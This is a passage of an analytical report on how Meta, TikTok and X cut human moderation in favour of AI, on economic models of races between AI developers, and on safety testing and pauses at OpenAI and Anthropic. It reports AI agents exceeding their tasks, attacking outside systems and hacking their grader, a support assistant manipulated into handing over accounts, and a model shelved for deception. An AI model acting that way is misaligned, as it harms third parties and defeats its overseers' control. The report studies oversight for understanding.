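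A convincing test would use a random sample of posts, including ones that neither the software nor a user had flagged. Fluent speakers of each language would judge the decisions without knowing whether a person or an AI had made them. Meta would publish the results and sample sizes by language and type of violation, and let an outside auditor check the work. It would also need to repeat the test, because scammers change their methods once they learn what the software catches.

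Some insiders complained in June that Meta had too few measures of how well its moderation AI was performing, which the company denied. Meta is starting to use AI to estimate how much violating content remains on its platforms, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). If the AI that estimates violations misses the same kinds of posts as the AI that removes them, harmful posts could spread while the official figures improve.

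Appeals offer a partial check. The European Commission reports that, since the DSA took effect, platforms in the EU have reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally. People mostly appeal when they think the platform got it wrong, so this isn't the error rate for all decisions. But if Meta published separate reversal rates for AI and human decisions, and had people decide the appeals, a growing gap between the two rates would be a useful warning.

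### Why a profitable company cut moderation

Meta made about $60 billion in profit in 2025, so it was far above break-even. *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, published by The Decoder, cites a Financial Times report that AI moderation should save the company billions of dollars a year. According to heise online, the newspaper's sources suggested that the main aim was to help pay for Meta's AI investments. Meta denies that cost is the reason and says the aim is better moderation.

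Meta has less spare cash than one would expect from its profits. It plans to spend at least $130 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, and analysts expect this to use up all the cash its business generates that year. Reuters reported in March that the company was planning layoffs to offset these costs (SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026)). Even if AI moderation saved $3 billion a year, that would cover little more than 2% of the infrastructure spending. Meta could have afforded to keep its moderators, but every department has a reason to find savings when the company is spending this much.

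Competition plays a part here, though rivals haven't forced down the price of Meta's advertising. Meta is spending heavily to keep up in AI. The year before, when Meta was automating reviews of the risks in new features, WYSU named growing competition from TikTok, OpenAI and Snap as one reason the company wanted to move faster. A social media monopolist might have felt the same pressure if it also wanted to build leading AI models.

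Politics matters too. In January 2025, Meta loosened its rules to allow more speech, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Donald Trump's election a "cultural tipping point". The company has also softened its language about enforcement in its risk reports to the EU, according to Digital Watch's *US platforms signal political shift in DSA risk reports*.

Meta's change in rules makes it harder to see the effects of automation. *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* (Hutchinson, 2026) cites a Center for Countering Digital Hate report that found hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta had started allowing more such speech before it announced its AI plan, so much of the increase could have happened even with every moderator still in place. Meta's wrongful removals also fell, but Social Media Today notes that the company was doing less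 to find harmful content, so it had fewer chances to remove something by mistake.

### Project OT

The May layoffs were part of a wider plan, Project OT (Organization Transformation), which Zuckerberg and senior Meta executives devised in January 2026. AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would do much of the daily work of thousands of employees. Small groups of staff would supervise the agents, and planners considered scenarios that cut some teams by as much as 60%, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*, which summarises a Reuters investigation. Meta says these scenarios covered only certain teams and included moving people to other jobs.

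Meta planned layoffs in two waves, in May and November. On May 19, hours before the first wave, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Meta went ahead with the May layoffs and moved another 7,000 people into AI work. Zuckerberg later told staff not to expect more company-wide layoffs in 2026.

Reuters couldn't establish why Zuckerberg dropped the second wave. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* describes three pressures at the time: employees were in revolt, early data suggested the agents were underperforming, and some investors doubted that Meta's AI spending would pay off. Any of these could have been decisive.

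The best-known figures on the agents' performance come from an internal post in June, after the decision. Code changes to Meta's internal systems had risen by 220% in a year, but changes that reached users as new or improved features had risen by only 36%. People checking every change would have had 3.2 times as many to check as a year earlier, or about 2.4 times as many per feature. Checking only a sample would have kept the cost down but let more mistakes through.

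Major technical and security incidents rose by 40% on the previous year, and staff spent 70% more time dealing with them, which offset part of what Meta saved on writing code. Infrastructure teams had raised concerns about reliability in March, before the May decision. According to an internal post in April, unchecked agents were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute".

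In June, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into giving them access to about 20,000 Instagram accounts. The company had launched the assistant in March and started using it to help people who couldn't log in. Human agents can be tricked too, but a trick that works on software keeps working until someone notices.

Meta held back from further job cuts under Project OT but continued with AI moderation. The liability share may help explain why. When an agent breaks Meta's own systems, Meta loses engineers' time and perhaps revenue, but when its moderation software wrongly bans a shopkeeper's account, the shopkeeper bears most of the loss. This is only a plausible reading, since nobody outside the company knows what changed Zuckerberg's mind, and Meta also believes its software moderates better than people do.

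### TikTok's cuts in Europe

TikTok cut moderators in several European cities. In 2025, it planned to close a trust and safety team of about 150 people in Berlin, and the team went on strike in protest. In August that year, it told staff in London that several hundred trust and safety jobs were at risk, and Britain's Trades Union Congress later put the number at 439. TikTok said it was concentrating the work in fewer places and using more technology.

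The unions argued that AI wasn't ready to replace people who understand local language and culture. In London, the Communication Workers Union also objected that the announcement came shortly before staff were due to vote on union recognition. If the layoffs were partly meant to avoid a union, savings on moderation don't fully explain them.

The DSA reports show a much larger decline than these two offices can explain. TikTok had 6,354 moderators covering the EU in October 2024 and 3,738 in the first half of 2026, a fall of 41% (Drecksler, 2026, *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU*). The Berlin team would account for only about 6% of the 2,616 lost positions, and moving jobs between EU offices wouldn't have reduced the total. The decline had stopped by 2026, when TikTok reported 64 more moderators than in the previous half-year.

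TikTok's main evidence that it can manage with fewer people is the share of removals that its software makes without human review. That share was 93.8% in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*, and 94.1% in the first half of 2026. But it can rise simply because human moderators find fewer harmful posts. Suppose software removes 94 posts and people remove 6. If the company dismisses half its moderators and the rest find only 3, the automated share rises to 97%, although the software is no better and more harmful posts stay up.

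TikTok's European business was losing money when the cuts began, though its operating loss narrowed from $1.4 billion in 2023 to $485 million in 2024, while revenue grew by 38% to $6.3 billion. If each moderator cost $40,000 a year, employing 2,616 fewer would save about $105 million a year, equal to about a fifth of the 2024 loss. But TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, makes tens of billions of dollars a year in profit and could easily have afforded the moderators. Whether TikTok counts as a firm with thin margins depends on whether its managers had to meet a target for Europe or for the whole group.

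### Moderator counts across the industry

An earlier round of DSA reports allows a rough comparison between platforms. According to Social Media Today's *Does X now have a lot fewer moderators than other apps*, X had one moderator for every 60,249 EU users, LinkedIn one for every 41,652, TikTok one for every 22,586 and Meta one for every 17,600. TikTok's ratio for the first half of 2026 works out at about one for every 50,600, nearly as many users per moderator as X had in the earlier reports.

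Meta's ratio overstates its EU staffing because it counts all 15,000 of the company's content reviewers, many of whom also handle posts from outside the EU. If half their work concerned other countries, the true figure would be one reviewer for every 35,200 users.

In May 2024, the European Commission noted that X had also cut its moderators by almost 20% since its October 2023 report, and that they now covered seven EU languages instead of eleven. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) notes that the records of moderation decisions X sends to the EU contradict its own transparency reports. The discrepancy is in decisions, not staff numbers, but it is a reason to doubt X's record-keeping and to treat its staffing figures with some caution.

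Moderator numbers fell at X and TikTok, and Meta has said it will use fewer outside reviewers. These are some of the largest platforms, but this doesn't establish a decline across the industry. Totals are also a poor guide to which users the remaining moderators serve. INACH, a network of groups that combat online hate, compared reports from Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube and found that all four had very limited capacity in less widely spoken languages. Cutting a platform's total by a few per cent could therefore remove its only reviewers in one of those languages.

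### Whether advertisers or the law slowed the cuts

Advertisers have less power over Meta than over X. More than a thousand companies joined a boycott of Facebook over hate speech in July 2020, yet Meta's revenue from July to September was 22% higher than a year earlier. This was because Meta sells advertising to millions of small businesses that can't easily do without it. EMARKETER's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation processes with AI* warns that AI moderation could put more advertisements next to harmful posts. Meta's advertisers might object, but to leave they would need somewhere else to reach the same customers. More competition between platforms would make their threat to leave more credible, which could protect moderation.

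The DSA hasn't prevented large cuts. It makes platforms count their moderators but sets no minimum, and TikTok's 41% reduction came while the law was in force. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for misleading users with its paid blue ticks and for failures over its advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not for moderator cuts.

The law does protect some human review by forbidding platforms from deciding users' complaints by automated means alone, so Meta can't lawfully leave appeals in the EU entirely to AI. Users can also take a dispute to an independent body, usually at the platform's expense. These bodies overturned 52% of the decisions on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. They reviewed only about 1,800 disputes, too few to affect a large company's budget.

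On November 30, 2026, Meta avoided a fine in another DSA case by agreeing to let EU users report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). Easier reporting will probably bring in more reports. Meta can handle them by hiring reviewers or giving more of the work to AI, and the DSA leaves that choice largely to the company until a user complains about the result.

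## Models and experiments on races between AI developers

Meta had wide margins when it cut moderation, but it was also spending heavily to keep up with its rivals in AI. Race models describe this kind of pressure, where firms compete on speed instead of price. In the break-even example, a monopolist checks its machines as lightly as a firm with rivals does, but in the best-known race model, a developer would take every precaution if no rival could finish first.

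### How a lead pays for safety

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The model has three main quantities:

- Capability is how quickly a team could build the AI if it took no precautions. Chance gives each team a value between 0 and a maximum, µ.
- Safety, S, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). It is the chance that the team's AI, if it finishes first, works without causing a disaster.
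- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds a rival winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

The team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first, so each unit of safety costs a unit of speed.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by D. If the leader chooses safety S, the second team can overtake it only by going slightly below S − D. Winning that way is worth about S − D to the second team, while letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)·S. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

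(1 − e)·S ≥ S − D, which simplifies to S ≤ D/e

In the paper's model, the leader chooses the highest level of safety that still lets it win, which is S = D/e, or full safety if D/e is more than 1.

A lead of 0.2 means the leader could accept a fifth of the delay that full safety requires and still finish level with a rival that takes no precautions. If e = 1, the leader chooses a safety of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. The second team could win only by taking no precautions, which would make a disaster certain. If e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance falls to 60%. The second team could then win with a safety of 0.2, but it would gain nothing, because the leader's success is also worth 0.2 to it (0.5 × 0.4). Once e is 0.2 or less, the leader takes full precautions.

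Sharing the prize is one way to reduce enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a pledge by developers to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Suppose enmity starts at e = 1 and the winner gives half the prize to causes that every team values as much as its own success. Effective enmity then falls to 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 doubles its safety to 0.4. If the teams value those causes only 60% as much as their own success, safety rises only to 0.32.

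### More teams and more knowledge

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, and so does telling the teams how capable everyone is. The table applies the paper's formulas to teams with e = 1 and µ = 2.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

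With more teams, the best two are likely to be closer together. The average gap between them is µ/(n + 1), where n is the number of teams. For µ = 2, it falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five. When no team knows its position, more rivals matter instead because each team is less likely to win, and so has less to lose from making its own AI riskier.

Knowing where each team stands is dangerous because the leader finds out when a rival is close behind. In this example, two teams that can't tell who is ahead both take full precautions, but they take very few if they learn that they are nearly level.

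Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk of disaster. When each team knows only its own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many rivals. With e = 0.5 and µ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%. Even so, Armstrong and colleagues think encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

### When cheaper computing power makes AI safer

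Safety and speed need not trade off one for one. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, give each firm a choice of how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. Higher performance improves its chance of winning. The two formulas are

performance = B · (computing power for performance)^β

safety = A · (computing power for safety)^α / performance^θ

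A and B measure how productive the firm is at each kind of work, and α and β measure how much extra computing power helps. θ, the "safety tax", measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. Safety here means the odds against the firm causing a disaster, so a value of 9 is a 90% chance of avoiding one.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and cheaper chips lead a firm to double both kinds of computing power. Performance rises by 41% whatever the safety tax, θ. If θ = 0.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster improve by 19%. If θ = 1, they stay the same. If θ = 2, they get 29% worse, even though the firm has doubled its spending on safety in real terms.

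A firm could respond by shifting more of its computing power to safety. But Jensen and colleagues calculated what identical rivals would do and found that cheaper computing power made the race safer only if θ was below α/β. They checked this numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove it in general. The result is still a reason not to judge safety by budgets, since a firm's safety budget can grow while its systems become more dangerous.

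Subsidies can also raise or lower safety. Making computing power almost free for one firm gives it a lead large enough to let it be very safe. A small subsidy may do harm if it brings a weaker firm level with the leader, because both then have more reason to cut corners. Helping a slightly more cautious firm can also backfire if its rival responds by taking more risks.

### A safety threshold that moves

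In these models, firms choose once and can't respond to what their rivals do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) instead lets two firms change speed at any time, from a complete pause (0) to full speed (1). Society's ability to handle AI safely improves at a steady rate, g, that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below this threshold. Above it, a disaster can strike at any moment and would permanently end both firms' profits.

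The firms can race at full speed or pace themselves by advancing with the threshold. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases, and shrink at a lower rate β as its rival's does. In the simplest version of the model, the hazard (the rate at which disasters strike) is the same anywhere above the threshold. Three outcomes are then possible:

| Hazard | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | The firms race |
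| Between the two limits | Either racing or pacing can last |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing can last, but racing at all times cannot |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, racing adds half a unit of capability per period compared with pacing. If both firms race, their profits grow faster by 0.5 × (2 − 1) = 0.5 per period, so both would accept a hazard below 0.5. At such a hazard, an agreement to slow down would leave them worse off, so neither would keep it.

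If the hazard is above 1, the leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does. It loses 0.5 × 2 = 1 in growth per period, but avoids a larger hazard until the rival catches up. If the hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both firms would be better off if they both slowed down, but they both race if each expects the other to.

The firms weigh only their own profits, so a hazard that is low for them may be far too high for everyone else. When the hazard is below the lower limit, the problem is the same as when the firms bear a small share of liability, and making them pay for more of the harm would do more good than helping them cooperate. Faster progress on safety also helps, partly because it reduces the gain from racing.

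*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that the size of a catastrophe doesn't deter racing, because the same risk enters every player's payoff and cancels out of their decisions about when to deploy. This is plausible if a firm expects the catastrophe whichever firm deploys first. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, the leader can reduce the danger by pausing, so a larger danger gives it more reason to pause. However, the leader will still race if AI is already so far past the threshold that safety would take too long to catch up.

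Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm keeps its latest systems hidden for a time L before release, it can build a lead of (1 − g)·L before its rival notices. At intermediate hazards, pacing may last only if this delay is short enough. Outside evaluators who can see a firm's unreleased systems could therefore help firms trust each other to go slowly.

### Eighteen months or sixty-nine

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between three AI companies, using illustrative numbers. The model covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI can automate the engineering of machine-learning systems and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety research gets 5% of each company's computing power, and the company chooses how to split the rest between capability research and customers.

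Going slower gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but two forces discourage a lab from waiting. The first is the contest, since a lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a large commercial prize. The second is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab would wipe out all three labs, but each considers only its own third of the loss its speed might cause.

One way to compare these forces is to ask how much a month's delay must reduce the hazard, added up over the whole takeoff period, before a lab will accept it. Under a common rule that sets one research share for every lab, the answer is the monthly discount rate, r, which reflects the cost of waiting for profits. For a racing lab it is

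N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π

where N is the number of labs, κ is how strongly an earlier arrival improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. With r = 0.25%, N = 3, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the first part is 0.75% and the second is 7.5%. A racing lab therefore demands about 33 times as large a reduction as the common rule would.

| | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
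|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Race without the hazard externality | 3.1% | About 37 months | 33% |
| Race without the contest | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The contest's share of the risk gap between the race and the common rule depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first, because the two forces multiply each other. Removing the contest first eliminates 63 of the gap's 69 percentage points, or 91%. If the hazard externality is removed first, that eliminates 42 points, and removing the contest then eliminates the other 27, or about 39% of the gap. Gan averages the two orders and attributes about 65% of the gap to the contest.

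More labs make the race faster and riskier. Going from two labs to four or five shortens the takeoff period from about 28 months to less than 15 and raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 81%. One lab's restraint helps only a little. If one of three labs slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls to 57%.

### Why a bigger safety budget helps so little

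Suppose a rule makes every lab spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%. The risk in the race falls only from 75% to 53.6%. Because AI is now safer at any given speed, the labs go faster, raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power and leaving nothing for customers.

With the same 25% safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk is 4.1%. With the common rule and the original 5% safety share, it is still only 5.8%, so nearly all of the reduction in risk comes from going slower. This is why Gan expects the race to stay as fast as before under the White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

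The source of the extra computing power matters too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper about a single regulated lab, compares taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. In the main scenario, taking it from customers and spending more of it early cuts the risk from 75% to 51%. When any delay was limited to 12 months, the best rule tested that also allowed cuts to capability research came within a percentage point of that result. A regulator with that limit would therefore get much of the available benefit without cutting capability research.

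All these percentages depend on assumptions about a hypothetical future. The 18 months and the 75% risk come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose the value of κ that makes three racing labs spend 50% of their computing power on research and finish in 18 months, so the model produced the 69 months but not the 18.

The results depend a good deal on the starting risk. If a full-speed race has a 25% chance of catastrophe, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%, and the contest explains less than half of the gap on average. With a starting risk below about 12%, no value of κ makes the labs race as the scenario requires. Surveys of AI researchers give typical estimates of 5% to 10%, although the researchers weren't asked to assume a full-speed race.

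The benefit of delay also depends on safety knowledge growing with time. If it didn't grow, labs wouldn't slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule. The common rule also almost stops capability research at first, which governments and companies might not accept. If the rule can delay the end of the takeoff period by no more than a year, the chance of catastrophe is still 47%.

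### An experimental race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race. They recruited participants online, paired them and told each to act as a company developing a technology. The main analysis covers 338 people.

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe moved them 1.5. The points they earned in the round also depended on both choices:

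| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The game lasted at least five rounds, and each later round had a 20% chance of ending it. The player who had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. But a winner could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

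Participants chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and about 56% when it was 60% or 90%. Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the data supported neither prediction.

The size of the prize may explain why the higher maximum risk made so little difference. Suppose a game lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe ties and earns 59 points. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the whole prize. At a maximum risk of 60%, that player's chance of a setback is less than 7%, and the average payoff is about 103 points. At 90%, the chance is 10% and the average is about 99.

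The strongest pattern was that people copied their rivals. The odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round. For example, a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe would become about 70%.

The evidence that falling behind leads to unsafe choices is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, being one step further behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 34%, for example from an even chance to about 57%. This result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out players' first-round choices. After choosing Unsafe, players tended instead to be more likely to choose it again if they were further ahead. Across all situations combined, a player's position made no clear difference.

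Fernández Domingos and Han hadn't planned these analyses in advance, and they caution that the associations may not be causal. The experiment also can't show how much competition contributed, because every participant had a rival and the rules of the contest never changed. A comparison group who developed the technology alone, with the same risks and rewards, would help to measure that. Unsafe winners also harmed only themselves, whereas the main worry about AI is harm to other people.

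### Races and thin margins compared

The four main models make different assumptions about what firms can choose and what they gain by being ahead:

| Model | What firms choose | What being ahead brings | What a disaster costs the firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Safety, once | The whole prize | Everything the AI was worth to them |
| Jensen and colleagues | Spending on safety and performance, once | Better odds of the prize | The prize and a further loss |
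| Fudenberg and Koh | Speed, at every moment | Higher profits | All future profits |
| Gan | Speed, once | Better odds of the prize | Everything the labs stand to earn |

None of these models is about a firm that barely breaks even. The labs in Gan's model can take all the computing power away from their customers without losing anything they care about, which no company with thin margins could do. The models therefore don't support the claim that safety cuts cluster near the break-even point. They suggest that a firm with comfortable profits will cut safety if the prize is large enough and a rival is close, as Uber may have done when it removed the second operator from its test cars.

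All four models also assume that developers benefit from being ahead. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that they often don't. Companies that arrive later can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait until the regulations are clearer. A railroad gains little by automating its track inspections a month before its rival, but a robotaxi company might gain more from a lead if the first service in a city keeps its customers.

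Another difference is that a disaster in these models ruins every firm, so even selfish rivals have a reason to hold back together. Most deployers don't have that reason. For example, TD Bank's failures didn't close other banks, and a wrongful ban on Instagram doesn't harm TikTok.

The hazard externality, however, applies well beyond races. A lab that considers only a third of the industry's losses is like a firm with a liability share of one third, and would take too much risk even without a prize for speed. The true share is even lower, because the calculation counts only the labs' losses. Competition matters here only because it divides the industry's losses among more firms.

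Competition can also improve safety where customers notice the failures. Trout argues that making an AI product safer is often hard to distinguish from making it better, so fierce competition should lead developers to invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. The exception is rare catastrophes, which don't affect a product's everyday quality.

Gan's result about the 25% safety share suggests that when regulators require a company to spend more on monitoring, the company may use the extra protection to deploy its systems sooner or more widely, which cancels part of the benefit. Rules based on results, such as the defect limits in the railroads' waiver, are harder to get around in this way.

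The models seem to disagree about whether companies should publish more. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams make a single choice and can't respond to one another, and knowing rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can respond, so openness lets each one see that the other is keeping to a safe pace. Robotaxi companies that published how often their cars need help would reveal both how close the race is and whether anyone is cutting oversight. Openness is therefore more likely to help when companies or regulators can act on what they learn.

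Race models apply best to oversight that slows a lab down. Suppose three labs are tied in a race for a $100 billion prize, κ has the value Gan uses, and one lab spends an extra month on safety tests. Its chance of winning falls from 33.3% to about 31.7%, an expected loss of $1.6 billion. If the testers cost $10 million, the delay costs 160 times as much as the testers, so a lab under pressure would save far more by shortening the tests than by dismissing the testers. Monitoring a system after its release causes no such delay, so a race gives a company little reason to cut it unless the same engineers or chips could speed up the next model.

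## Safety testing and oversight at frontier AI companies

If race models are right, a frontier AI company will shorten its safety tests when a rival is close. OpenAI seems to have done this in 2024 and 2025. But in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each held back work on their most advanced systems for weeks, even though their rivals were as close as ever.

### Shorter tests and dissolved teams

*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (Financial Times, 2025) reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangerous abilities. Testers had six months with GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week with a later model, o3. One person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. The Washington Post had reported in July 2024 that OpenAI squeezed GPT-4o's safety tests into one week.

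OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made the work faster and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It told the Post that it hadn't cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. Automation probably explains part of the change, since software can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for.

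The Financial Times' sources blamed pressure to release models quickly and stay ahead of rivals. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards a dangerous model needs, said the company might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and ensure it didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

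OpenAI also broke up safety teams. In July 2023, it set up a "superalignment" team to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people, and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. It dissolved the team in May 2024, after both leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That month, Fortune reported that the team never got close to its 20% and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. OpenAI said it was spreading the team's work across its other research groups.

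Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the team's share would have shrunk as the company added computing power. The 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had in mid-2023, and it was spread over four years. If OpenAI's total then grew tenfold, the full promised amount would be 2% of it.

These reports support the claim that firms cut oversight first, because OpenAI was spending far more on development while its testing time fell. But most of the reports rely on unnamed employees, and shorter tests aren't always worse. They are weaker evidence that thin margins cause such cuts, because investors were eager to fund OpenAI even though it was losing billions of dollars a year, and testers' wages were a tiny part of its costs.

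### The oversight gap

AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, and somebody has to check that work. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, define the "oversight gap" as

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

The oversight a company achieves is distinct from its capacity for oversight, meaning the expertise, staff and tools it has available. A company can have the capacity and still decide that using it costs too much.

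Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes a week to a company's training code, and 200 of them need an expert's review. The experts have time for 150 but review only 120, which leaves 80 unreviewed. The company lacks the staff for 50 of these and has chosen to skip the other 30. Only those 30 are evidence that it is economising on oversight it could provide.

Automation can widen or narrow the gap between the number of changes that need review and the number reviewed. If the agents' output triples, 600 changes a week need review. The agents also free researchers from writing code, which might let them review up to 400. The gap would be 200 if the researchers spent all the freed time reviewing, but 480 if they spent it developing new models and still reviewed only 120.

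Chan and colleagues list other ways automation could help or hurt oversight. AI agents leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which people wouldn't tolerate. But researchers who no longer write the code may lose the detailed knowledge needed to spot mistakes in it, much as experience declines in Catalini's model when machines take over routine work.

To measure the gap, companies would need to track how researchers spend their time, how they divide computing power, what their AI systems are allowed to do and how often those systems try to get around controls. The most useful measure, the number of errors reviewers miss in the AI's work, is probably also the hardest to collect. Chan and colleagues found little data on this, or on whether AI speeds up safety teams as much as other teams. They suggest that companies could share sensitive figures only with auditors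 or governments.

Two published figures suggest that frontier AI companies are spending more on oversight. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company's new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees from improving its models to alignment (getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend) and related work. Neither figure measures how much oversight the companies' work now needs, so the gap between the oversight needed and the oversight provided could still have grown.

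### What the companies held back in 2026

In the summer of 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents attacked computer systems they had not been asked to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also tried to hack the program grading them. OpenAI had been monitoring the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest, but not every run in which models could use tools. It responded by extending its monitoring and pausing some research.

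| When | Company | What it held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run for longer | The Hugging Face incident, and signs that its Astra model might be dangerously good at hacking |
| September 20 to October 1 | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
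| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests |
| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, by at least six weeks | To improve security and alignment |

Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for succeeding at tasks.

OpenAI had already paid to train GPT-6.1 Astra when it shelved the model. Internal safety tests had found more deception and more difficulty keeping to authorised tasks, according to Reuters (2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Northeast Utilities and TD Bank paid people to find problems and then did not fix them, whereas OpenAI stopped a release because of bad test results. The loss was moderate, since OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company acknowledges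 in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

OpenAI also favoured safety work while much of its research had stopped. Many projects had to move to more secure computers before they could restart, and the company moved safety and alignment projects first. OpenAI argues in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to document why a major reinforcement learning run is safe before continuing it. It admits that these documents can't yet be as rigorous as their equivalents in aviation or nuclear power.

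Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the company's six-week delay on November 30. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted it, and called it "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In the earlier example of three tied labs racing for $100 billion, a six-week delay would cost one lab about $2.3 billion in expected winnings.

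The effect on AI progress was probably much smaller. The AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. That is plausible, because Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research and its rivals didn't have to stop. But the estimate measures only time, and the delay could have been worth far more than a three-day postponement if Anthropic used the six weeks to make its model much harder to steal.

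Outsiders can't easily tell how much an announced pause actually delays a company's work. One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be very damaging if an employee exposed it. Someone with access to the company's original training schedule could settle the question.

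### Evaluators inside the companies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposed placing outsiders in AI companies as "embedded evaluators", with access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training as well as its finished models.

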